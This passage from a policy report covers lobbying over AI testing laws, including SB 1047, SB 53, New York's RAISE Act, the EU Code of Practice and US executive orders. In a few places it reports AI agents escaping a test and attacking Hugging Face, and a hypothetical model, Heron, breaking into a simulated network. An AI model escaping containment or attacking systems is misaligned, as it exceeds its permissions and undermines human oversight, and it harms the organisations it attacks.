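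Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act, as a warning to others. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost the Democratic primary in June. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", though it is hard to say that money decided the race when the side that spent more lost.

Other politicians behind AI legislation won their races. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a seat in Congress after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Manny Rutinel, who helped create Colorado's AI law, and Celeste Maloy, one of the representatives behind the SAFE AI Act, also won with Public First's help.

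Leading the Future backed Jay Obernolte, who drafted a testing bill, in his California primary. It called him and others "proven legislative champions", as quoted in Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. His draft would have required audits of large developers, but it would also have suspended many state rules, which the network's donors wanted.

Leading the Future won 85 percent of its races and Public First 59 percent, but these rates are weak evidence of which was more persuasive, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its most expensive gamble in the general election was the more than $4.1 million it spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a heavily Republican state. By late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races,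 according to an Intercept analysis reported by HR NEWS.

A super PAC can also influence politicians it spends nothing on. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, as saying that Leading the Future meant to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting regulation. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to write a testing bill. The claim is plausible but hard to check, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

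Some evidence suggests that the threat has limits. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly to the attack on Bores that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again.

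### Where the companies stand

OpenAI has changed its position more than once. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. In March 2025, under a president who disliked regulation, the company offered to cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and asked for relief from state AI laws in return. In September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it supported mandatory national rules with outside audits.

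In all three cases OpenAI preferred federal regulation to state regulation, but it became willing to accept stricter federal rules. Its support for mandatory audits may be sincere, since it had just seen its own agents attack another company. It may also have expected Congress to act and wanted to help shape the law. By then several states had passed their own laws, which made a single national rule more attractive. Brockman's donations make OpenAI's motives harder to judge, because he was funding opponents of strict regulation while the company was moving towards it.

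The table shows where the other main companies stand.

| Company | In favour of testing rules | Against them, or for lighter ones |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants a law that lets government block unsafe releases; funds Public First | Opposes blocking without published standards |
| Google | Gives CAISI early access; signed the September accord on outside audits | Its AI chief proposed a review that would start as voluntary |
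| Microsoft | Its president wants assessment before release under clear rules | Signed the letter against early limits on open models |
| Meta | Signed the accord | Opposed state AI laws; Zuckerberg lobbied against the May order |
| xAI | Gives CAISI early access; signed the accord | Musk lobbied against the May order |
| Nvidia | Signed the accord; its open letter supports evaluation | The same letter warns against early limits on open models |
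| Andreessen Horowitz | None found | Opposed state AI laws; its founders fund Leading the Future |

Business interests explain part of this. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when there are many developers. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, which would find a costly rule harder to bear than Google would. Anthropic sells closed models, so strict rules for open-weight models would hurt its rivals more than itself. But Anthropic and OpenAI both favoured the May testing order, even though it covered their own models.

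### Capture in both directions

Economists use "regulatory capture" for rules that serve an industry at the public's expense. Wei and colleagues count a policy outcome as capture only if industry influence caused it and it goes against the public interest. By this definition, a law that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

Capture can make a rule too weak or too strong. A company can lobby to weaken a rule, or it can welcome a strict one because smaller rivals will struggle to comply. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want lawmakers to turn their existing practices into rules so that competitors have to match them. Suppose a law requires tests that Heron's developer already runs. The law would cost that company nothing extra, but a start-up would have to pay for the tests. If the same law added a 60-day wait,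 Heron's developer would lose $120 million on each release. The company might therefore support the law in public and lobby in private to remove the wait.

Most of the experts interviewed were more worried about weak or absent regulation than about rules that protect big companies, the usual warning from opponents of testing rules. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI companies had no reason to build regulatory barriers against competitors because they hadn't yet commercialised their products, which is no longer true. The other said that such barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, which is still a good point about frontier models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, also says that technology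 companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. Its greater concern is that other groups, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, would use a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

The American laws passed so far don't look like attempts to keep small firms out, since revenue thresholds in California and Illinois exempt those firms from the main duties. Rules that require disclosure but can't stop a release are more consistent with the experts' worry that lobbying produces weak rules, though cautious legislators might have written the same rules without any lobbying. The claim that regulation protects incumbents is stronger for open-weight models, because a strict approval rule could favour companies that sell closed models, whatever their revenue.

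Officials can also serve an industry without meaning to. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who know little about a new technology turn for advice to the companies that dominate it, and that hasty rules make capture more likely. Waiting doesn't solve this if officials still depend on those companies for information when they act. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding researchers from sources outside industry. A well-funded public testing institute would help officials resist capture, because it could check both a company's claim that a test is impossible and a claim that only the largest companies can be trusted with a dangerous model.

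Most of the experts interviewed in 2024 didn't think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about the companies' influence. Wei and colleagues warn against calling a debate captured while it is still going on. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are much more critical and see a growing threat to the rule of law. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture in news articles published around large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is useful for finding out which methods companies use, but not for measuring how often they work, since reporters rarely write about lobbying that failed.

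### What a changed text proves

Suppose a bill gives the government 90 days to test Heron, the developer lobbies for 30, and the final law allows 30. The lobbying may have worked, but other causes could have led to the same text. The testing agency may have said that it didn't need 90 days, or security companies may have complained that they would get the model too late. The bill's sponsor may have needed one more vote, or may have asked for 90 days expecting to settle for 30.

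Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule can match a group's wishes without that group having captured the regulator. Large computer-aided studies of comments have found, at best, weak links between what commenters ask for and what final rules contain. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* notes that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws matched what Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted. It also matched the views on regulation of Sacks, then the president's adviser, so Trump might have signed it without the companies' lobbying.

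Better evidence would be a company's own wording appearing in a new draft soon after a meeting, or an account from the official who made the edit. The evidence is stronger if nobody else had asked for the change. Even then, the change may have improved the law, in which case the company had influence but this wasn't regulatory capture.

It is as easy to miss companies' influence on a bill as to see influence where there was none. If a legislator expects companies to oppose a bill and writes a weak one from the start, they don't need to change it. Comparing early and final drafts is still useful, but it shows only influence that came after the first draft.

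### Voters and the midterms

Public opinion, by contrast, favors testing. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security, Kahn reports. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, sponsored the poll. Its choice of questions may have affected the exact percentages, but different wording probably wouldn't eliminate such a large majority.

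In the same week, more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter organised by Humans First, a conservative group. They asked him to require that powerful models be tested and approved before release, which goes much further than the voluntary order he was about to sign. Trump postponed even that order, so on this occasion a few well-connected businessmen got more of what they wanted than most Republican voters did.

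The November elections gave politicians more reason to heed voters' concerns about AI. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. In one exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats won both houses, and several Democrats campaigned against the technology industry (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

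These results are weaker evidence about testing than they look. The 56 percent were answering a question about AI and data centres together, and many people dislike data centres because of their electricity bills. Voters in 43 cities chose to restrict data centres, but none of these votes was about testing models. HR NEWS notes that voters in pre-election polls didn't rank AI high among the issues that would decide their vote. Democrats also gained from a strong national swing, so it is hard to say how many seats they won because of AI.

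Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear the industry's money. But blocking a bill takes much less support than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have 56 seats, according to Lau and colleagues, so even if every Democrat voted for a testing law, it would need at least four Republican votes and then Trump's signature.

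## How state bills and the European rules changed under pressure

Legislatures in California and New York passed bills that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and they removed the ban before the law could take effect. In Europe the duty to test models survived, while companies fought over the document that spells it out. Comparing the texts shows which clauses were cut, but finding out who got them cut is often harder.

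### SB 1047 and the August 2024 amendments

State Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required a developer to write a safety protocol with a testing procedure before training began, and to be able to shut the model down. Before using the model for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as a chemical or biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and hire an outside auditor every year. It could not release the model or use it internally if there was an unreasonable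 risk of critical harm.

If this law had applied to the invented model Heron, which broke into a simulated company network in March, the developer would have had to complete the assessment before using Heron to write its own software. If the developer had gone ahead with the May launch without adequate safeguards, the attorney general could have asked a judge for an order against it.

Legislators had already softened the bill in August 2024, shortly before the final votes.

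| Clause | Before the August amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer owes the public | "Reasonable assurance" that the model won't cause critical harm | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties | Available before any harm | Only if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat |
| Lying in a statement to the state | Perjury | No criminal penalty |
| Supervision | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board within an existing agency |

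Anthropic had asked for two of these changes in a letter that July. It wanted the state to punish bad outcomes instead of policing safety practices in advance, because nobody yet knew which practices were best, and it opposed a new regulator. Wiener's office said it had accepted several, but not all, of the company's proposals. In August Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although he wasn't certain.

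The change to reasonable care was probably an improvement. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger Zvi, points out that reasonable care is the default standard in common law and doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is safe. No test could prove that anyway. The change to the penalties is harder to defend. A developer that skipped its tests would have faced a civil penalty only if harm followed, when it was too late to prevent it. The attorney general could still have sought a court order earlier, but only if he had learned that the tests were skipped.

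Some amendments strengthened the bill. In an earlier round, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing an exemption that let developers avoid most duties for models they judged safe. It also proposed outside audits from 2028, and the bill that reached Newsom moved the start to 2026.

### What the opponents wrote

The amendments didn't persuade the other companies. In August 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that the risks were a national security matter for the federal government to handle, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that moving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. OpenAI's argument for federal regulation was reasonable in principle, but Congress wasn't close to passing such a law.

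The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that arbitrary and shifting thresholds would burden start-ups. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but only another law could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. A start-up that spent $20 million on training would therefore have stayed exempt. The objection applied more to start-ups that hoped to spend $100 million soon, which could presumably have afforded an auditor.

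Meta had a better case when it objected on behalf of open-weight models. The legislators had made some allowances for these models. A developer didn't have to shut down copies it no longer controlled, and anyone who retrained a model using enough computing power and more than $10 million became responsible for the result. But suppose Heron is open-weight and a criminal spends $50,000 on removing its safeguards. Heron's original developer would still have had to show that it took reasonable care to prevent this, and might have been able to do so only by keeping the weights private. Supporters of the bill could reply that a model able to shut down a power grid shouldn't be available for anyone to download. That is a defensible position, but it means the bill would have restricted some open releases, as Meta said.

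The bill also had well-known supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Wiener defended the bill by saying that "we have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen".

### The veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

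Later events partly support Newsom's first objection, that SB 1047 would miss small models. Kimi K2 Thinking is more capable than GPT-4 but took far less computing power to train. But a year after vetoing the bill, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and is therefore open to the same objection.

His point about high-risk settings makes sense for software that screens job applicants, which does little harm until an employer uses it. It is weaker for a model that can break into networks, because the danger comes from what the model can do. An attacker can misuse it even if its developer sells it as a chatbot for writing newsletters.

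It is hard to say how much the companies' lobbying influenced Newsom. He opened his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that drives progress. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed the bill, thanked him and said that SB 1047 would have stifled AI innovation. Yet he expressly disagreed with people who said that California had no role in regulating national-security risks, which had been OpenAI's main argument against the bill. He also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

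Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that Newsom's veto had forfeited the country's most promising chance to put guardrails around AI.

### What SB 53 left out

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that leading researchers would help California develop new safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, took its "trust but verify" approach from the researchers' report.

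| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Assess the risk of critical harm and keep repeatable records | Publish the results of the developer's own assessments |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | No release or internal use | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some near misses | Usually within 15 days, and mostly after actual harm |
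| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's training-compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

If Heron's developer spent $500 million on computing to train the model, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The fine for a later violation could have exceeded the $60 million that the developer saves by skipping a month of tests. But SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can fine a developer that hasn't harmed anyone, such as one that fails to publish its framework.

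SB 1047's incident clause has turned out to matter more than it seemed to at the time. It would have required a report when a model acted without a user's request, or when important technical controls failed, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Both happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI could have disputed that the risk of critical harm had increased, but staying silent would have been much harder than under SB 53, which state officials said didn't require a report.

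Supporters of SB 53 say California was right to start with disclosure. According to the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi helped to write, a government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives a government evidence for better rules later. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the same dilemma in its analysis of SB 53 and warns that waiting could make it impossible to reduce some risks.

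This is a good defence of leaving out the release ban, since in 2024 nobody had a reliable way to decide when a model's risk was unreasonable. But it does little to defend dropping the audit and the repeatable test records, which would have produced the kind of evidence that SB 53's supporters wanted.

### New York removes its release ban

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Most of it dealt with transparency, but DLA Piper (2025) identified two duties that went further. Developers had to put appropriate safeguards in place and couldn't deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the firm, called such duties "fundamentally different" from describing the risks, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

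Hochul signed the bill on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions.

| Clause | As first signed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
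| Developers with the main duties | Those that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm the law is meant to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Urgent incidents | 72 hours, as for any other incident | 24 hours if lives are at risk |
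| Supervisor | The state's homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules |

Cooley also says the amendment removed clauses requiring a yearly outside audit and protecting whistleblowers. But Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which compares California's law with the bill New York's legislature passed in June, lists whistleblower protections only for California. Legislators may have cut them before that vote, so the governor may not have been responsible for their removal.

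The New York Times reported in December 2025 that Hochul had proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after lobbying by the technology industry, and that legislators had agreed to make her changes in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) already listed the lower penalties that month, although the text she signed still contained the higher ones, as Orrick (2026) noted in January. Companies had pressed the governor for changes, but it's less clear whether any of them asked for the particular ones she proposed. Much of the new wording came from California's law, which legislators there had already debated and companies were preparing to obey.

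Hochul's version has advantages. A developer can write one framework for both states. The new office can add reporting duties as the technology changes. Large developers must tell the office who owns them and pay for its work, so it depends less on the state budget. The lower casualty figure covers smaller disasters. One weakness of the ban was that a developer could have tested Heron thoroughly, released it in good faith and still lost in court because a judge thought the remaining risk unreasonable. The Future of Privacy Forum classes the ban as "strict liability", which means liability even for someone who was careful.

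Even so, the amendment removed the only clause that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. Under the first version, New York's attorney general could have asked a judge to stop the launch because of Heron's break-in. Now the developer can launch the model as long as it has published and followed its framework. Instead of deleting the ban, legislators who thought it too vague could have defined unreasonable risk or protected developers that had passed an agreed test.

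The smaller fines probably matter less. A company with $65 billion in annual revenue takes in $10 million in about 80 minutes and $30 million in about four hours. Even $30 million is only half the $60 million that Heron's developer would save by skipping its tests.

The amendment also changed which companies and models the law covers. Suppose a new company has raised a billion dollars, spent $300 million of it on training models and sold almost nothing. The first version treated it as a large developer, but the amended one doesn't. A small company can therefore be exempt even if its model is large. The first version also covered some models made by distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to National Law Review. Legislators dropped that part, although distilled models are among the most likely to be both cheap and dangerous.

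### Overriding the states

Companies that disliked these bills could also ask Congress to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI rules as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep it. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband.

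The moratorium's supporters said that a company can't sensibly follow 50 sets of rules for one model, and that a patchwork of state laws would help China. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, who pointed out that Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state rules it would block. Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt for a technology that was changing so fast. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a last-minute compromise had collapsed and even the moratorium's leading supporter, Senator Ted Cruz, then voted to remove it. But the vote did show that a ban on state rules couldn't pass without federal rules to replace them.

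On 11 December 2025, Trump tried an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money. He also asked for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois later passed a law with an audit requirement that neither California nor New York has. In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, and the law firm Cooley advised companies to keep obeying them until Congress or the courts acted. In December 2026 California's SB 53 was still in force. The order mainly moved the argument back to Congress, where bills such as the FRONTIER Act now combine pre-emption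 of state laws with federal safety duties.

The order may also have influenced the states indirectly. A governor who expects a federal lawsuit has a reason to copy a law that companies already follow, and New York's new text is close to California's. There is no public evidence that this was Hochul's motive, and she had other reasons for the changes she asked legislators to make. Whatever her motive, the copying weakens the case for pre-emption. Cooley thinks one compliance programme can cover both states if it allows for differences such as New York's shorter reporting deadline. The complaint about 50 conflicting laws is much stronger for rules on hiring or chatbots than for frontier model testing, where three states have passed very similar laws.

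### Drafting the EU Code of Practice

Thirteen experts began drafting the EU's voluntary Code of Practice in September 2024, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Companies that wanted changes could take their objections to the drafters and threaten not to sign, without having to persuade a legislature.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the German group LobbyControl based their investigation, *Coded for Privileged Access*, on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. The investigation found that the drafters held special workshops for companies that make general-purpose models. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations couldn't attend, and sources said these organisations never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, they had to submit questions in advance and vote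 on which ones officials would answer. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. This was true, but the developers had far better access.

The campaigners also obtained documents in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the list of risks that developers must examine to an optional list. The third draft made that change. The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, and the change is fairly good evidence that they had influence, since it followed their request and matched it. The drafters might have made the change anyway, because discrimination depends heavily on how a customer uses a model.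 A bank that uses one to assess loans can test for discrimination better than the developer can. Campaigners answered that developers would now decide for themselves which harms were foreseeable enough to test for.

There is much less evidence about outside evaluation. A person at a nonprofit told the investigators that companies had resisted it, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The third draft, published in March 2025, would have required developers to get an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before release, unless they could show that the model was safe enough. The final Code of July 2025 still requires outsiders to evaluate the model, but leaves more of the judgement about overall risk to the developer. Developers can also skip outside evaluation if they can't find anyone qualified to do it.

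That exception is sensible while there are few good evaluators, because without it the shortage could stop every release. It could also become a loophole if a company starts looking for evaluators late or offers them poor terms. Even with the exception, the Code is stricter than the laws in California and New York, which don't require outside testing. Campaigners who predicted in spring 2025 that lobbying would ruin the Code were right about discrimination and copyright, but mostly wrong about testing for dangerous abilities.

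Other complaints concerned the organisations the Commission had hired to help run the drafting process: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and a think tank, CEPS. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to a firm that works with several model developers, and CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that campaigners planned to complain to the European Ombudsman about conflicts of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. The consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, which gave them some influence over what the drafters read but no vote on the text.

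The American government took the companies' side. Euronews (2025) reported that the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. According to Bloomberg, the US government also wanted the EU to pause the AI Act itself.

### Why companies signed, and why Meta didn't

The code was voluntary and would achieve little if nobody signed it, which gave the companies leverage. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, claimed that near the end of drafting the Commission gave a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz had until recently been a senior Commission official, and Oueslati works for a think tank that wants strong AI rules, so they knew the process well but weren't neutral. They argued that officials had started to measure success by signatures, which let companies threaten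 not to sign.

One participant from civil society described the Commission's approach more sympathetically, as giving companies not everything they wanted "but enough to get them to sign". Most of the leading developers did sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing commitments, and objected to the rest, especially the part on copyright.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The second objection had some basis, since the Act doesn't contain most of the Code's detailed steps. But the Act does require developers to evaluate their models, and that requirement had to be spelled out somewhere. Meta had already called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper, and Nemitz and Oueslati write that it announced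 in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, five months before the text was final. The changes in later drafts evidently didn't satisfy it.

Refusing to sign the Code gave Meta more freedom over how to test its models, but it must still obey the Act. If it releases a model with systemic risk in Europe, it must evaluate the model and show the Commission that its methods are good enough, which may be more work than following the Code.

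### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay to the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that August, but a year later the EU postponed those for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls medical devices.

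The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postpones the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so companies would have had to pay more to comply with rules that nobody had fully explained. Critics can fairly answer that the EU was responsible for much of that delay, and that people who lose a job or a loan to a faulty system must wait longer for protection.

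The text of the Omnibus doesn't support some critics' view that it retreats on frontier models too. Its amendments follow the order of the AI Act's articles and skip from Article 50, on labelling AI-generated content, to Article 56, on codes of practice. Article 55, which requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk, is therefore unchanged, as are Articles 51 and 52, which determine which models fall into that category.

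The Omnibus also widens the EU AI Office's enforcement role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. If Heron's developer also sells an assistant built on Heron, the Office will generally supervise both, whereas national authorities might otherwise have supervised the assistant. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, say that the Commission should give the Office enough permanent staff with the right technical skills, but don't specify how many.

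One amendment in the Omnibus does affect the testing rules for frontier models. It deletes the Commission's power, under the old Article 56, to formally approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati had urged the Commission to use that power if companies refused to sign, because the Code would then have become the official yardstick for everyone, including Meta. The Commission must now publish an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and developers may rely on a code it finds adequate.

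The EU says formal approval wasn't strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and don't create a presumption that a signatory complies with the Act. That is a fair point, and another paragraph of Article 56 still lets the Commission write common rules if it finds a code inadequate. But the Commission can no longer extend a code to companies that won't sign, even if it considers the code good. Refusing to sign is therefore slightly less risky, although the Commission can still fine those companies if their own tests fall short.

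## How the US federal testing order became voluntary

The White House's *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed in October 2023, created a federal duty to report safety tests almost two years before the EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In the spring of 2026, his own officials discussed a partly compulsory testing plan, then drafted a voluntary order. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that gave the government less time with each model than the draft did.

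### The duty that Trump removed

Biden told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Such a model might, for instance, help non-experts make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or escape human control by deceiving people. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

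Companies had to report any training they were doing or planning, who held a model's weights and how the weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done about any problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for the tests. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had run for a few named dangers, including biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication.

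Suppose Heron's developer had trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations while this order was in force. The developer would have told the Commerce Department about the training in advance and, after the March tests, reported that Heron had broken into the simulated network. It could still have launched Heron in May, because the order gave officials no power to stop a release. Before NIST wrote its guidance, a developer that had never tested Heron for hacking would have had no result to report.

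The threshold was also high. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, even GPT-5 would have fallen below it, though the department had the power to lower it. The government therefore probably lost few test results at first when the duty was removed. The bigger loss was the legal obligation, because developers could now decide whether to tell federal officials anything.

Under Trump, the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and people expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But it kept its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, continued testing models and published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

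### Why testing came back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications on its own. The company had shared the model with 50 organisations so they could find and patch flaws in their own software. The White House objected when Anthropic planned to add another 70, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Officials cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve its existing users and the government. The White House was trying to influence who could use a frontier model before it had written any rule about access.

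Around the same time, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director held one meeting with technology and cybersecurity companies and another with trade groups. On 4 May, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, reported that officials were considering a plan to require the Pentagon to test AI models used by federal, state and local governments. Reports describe this early version as mandatory, but it would have covered only models that governments used, so a developer could presumably have sold an untested model to everyone else.

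The next day the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before and after release. It had also renegotiated the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but only some involved unreleased models. The centre also had a new director, Chris Fall. His predecessor, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost the job after four days.

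Some officials made the coming review sound much stricter than it turned out to be. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared it with the way the government approves drugs, and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that officials likened it to an "FDA for AI". They may have meant the comparison loosely, but it implied that models would need government approval, which gave opponents a good reason to fear licensing.

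### The cancelled signing

The draft that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was already voluntary. Developers could choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received it. The draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, as the signed order later did. The White House had invited AI executives to the signing ceremony, but Trump called it off a few hours beforehand.

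Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. One unnamed source said Trump "just hates regulation" and Sacks hated the order too. The source dismissed the order as something wanted by "doomers", a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Lennett attributes that remark to Sacks, but Axios doesn't name the source. Meta and xAI didn't immediately respond to Axios' questions.

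Semafor's unnamed sources go further and say the executives persuaded the White House to drop the signing. They say Musk and others succeeded because they could appeal to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council, which Hassett runs.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. This is good evidence of what he thought, but not of who convinced him. If he already disliked regulation as much as the Axios source claimed, the calls may only have confirmed his doubts. But they probably helped stop the signing, since they came just before he changed his plans, and people familiar with the matter told two news organisations that the calls had influenced him.

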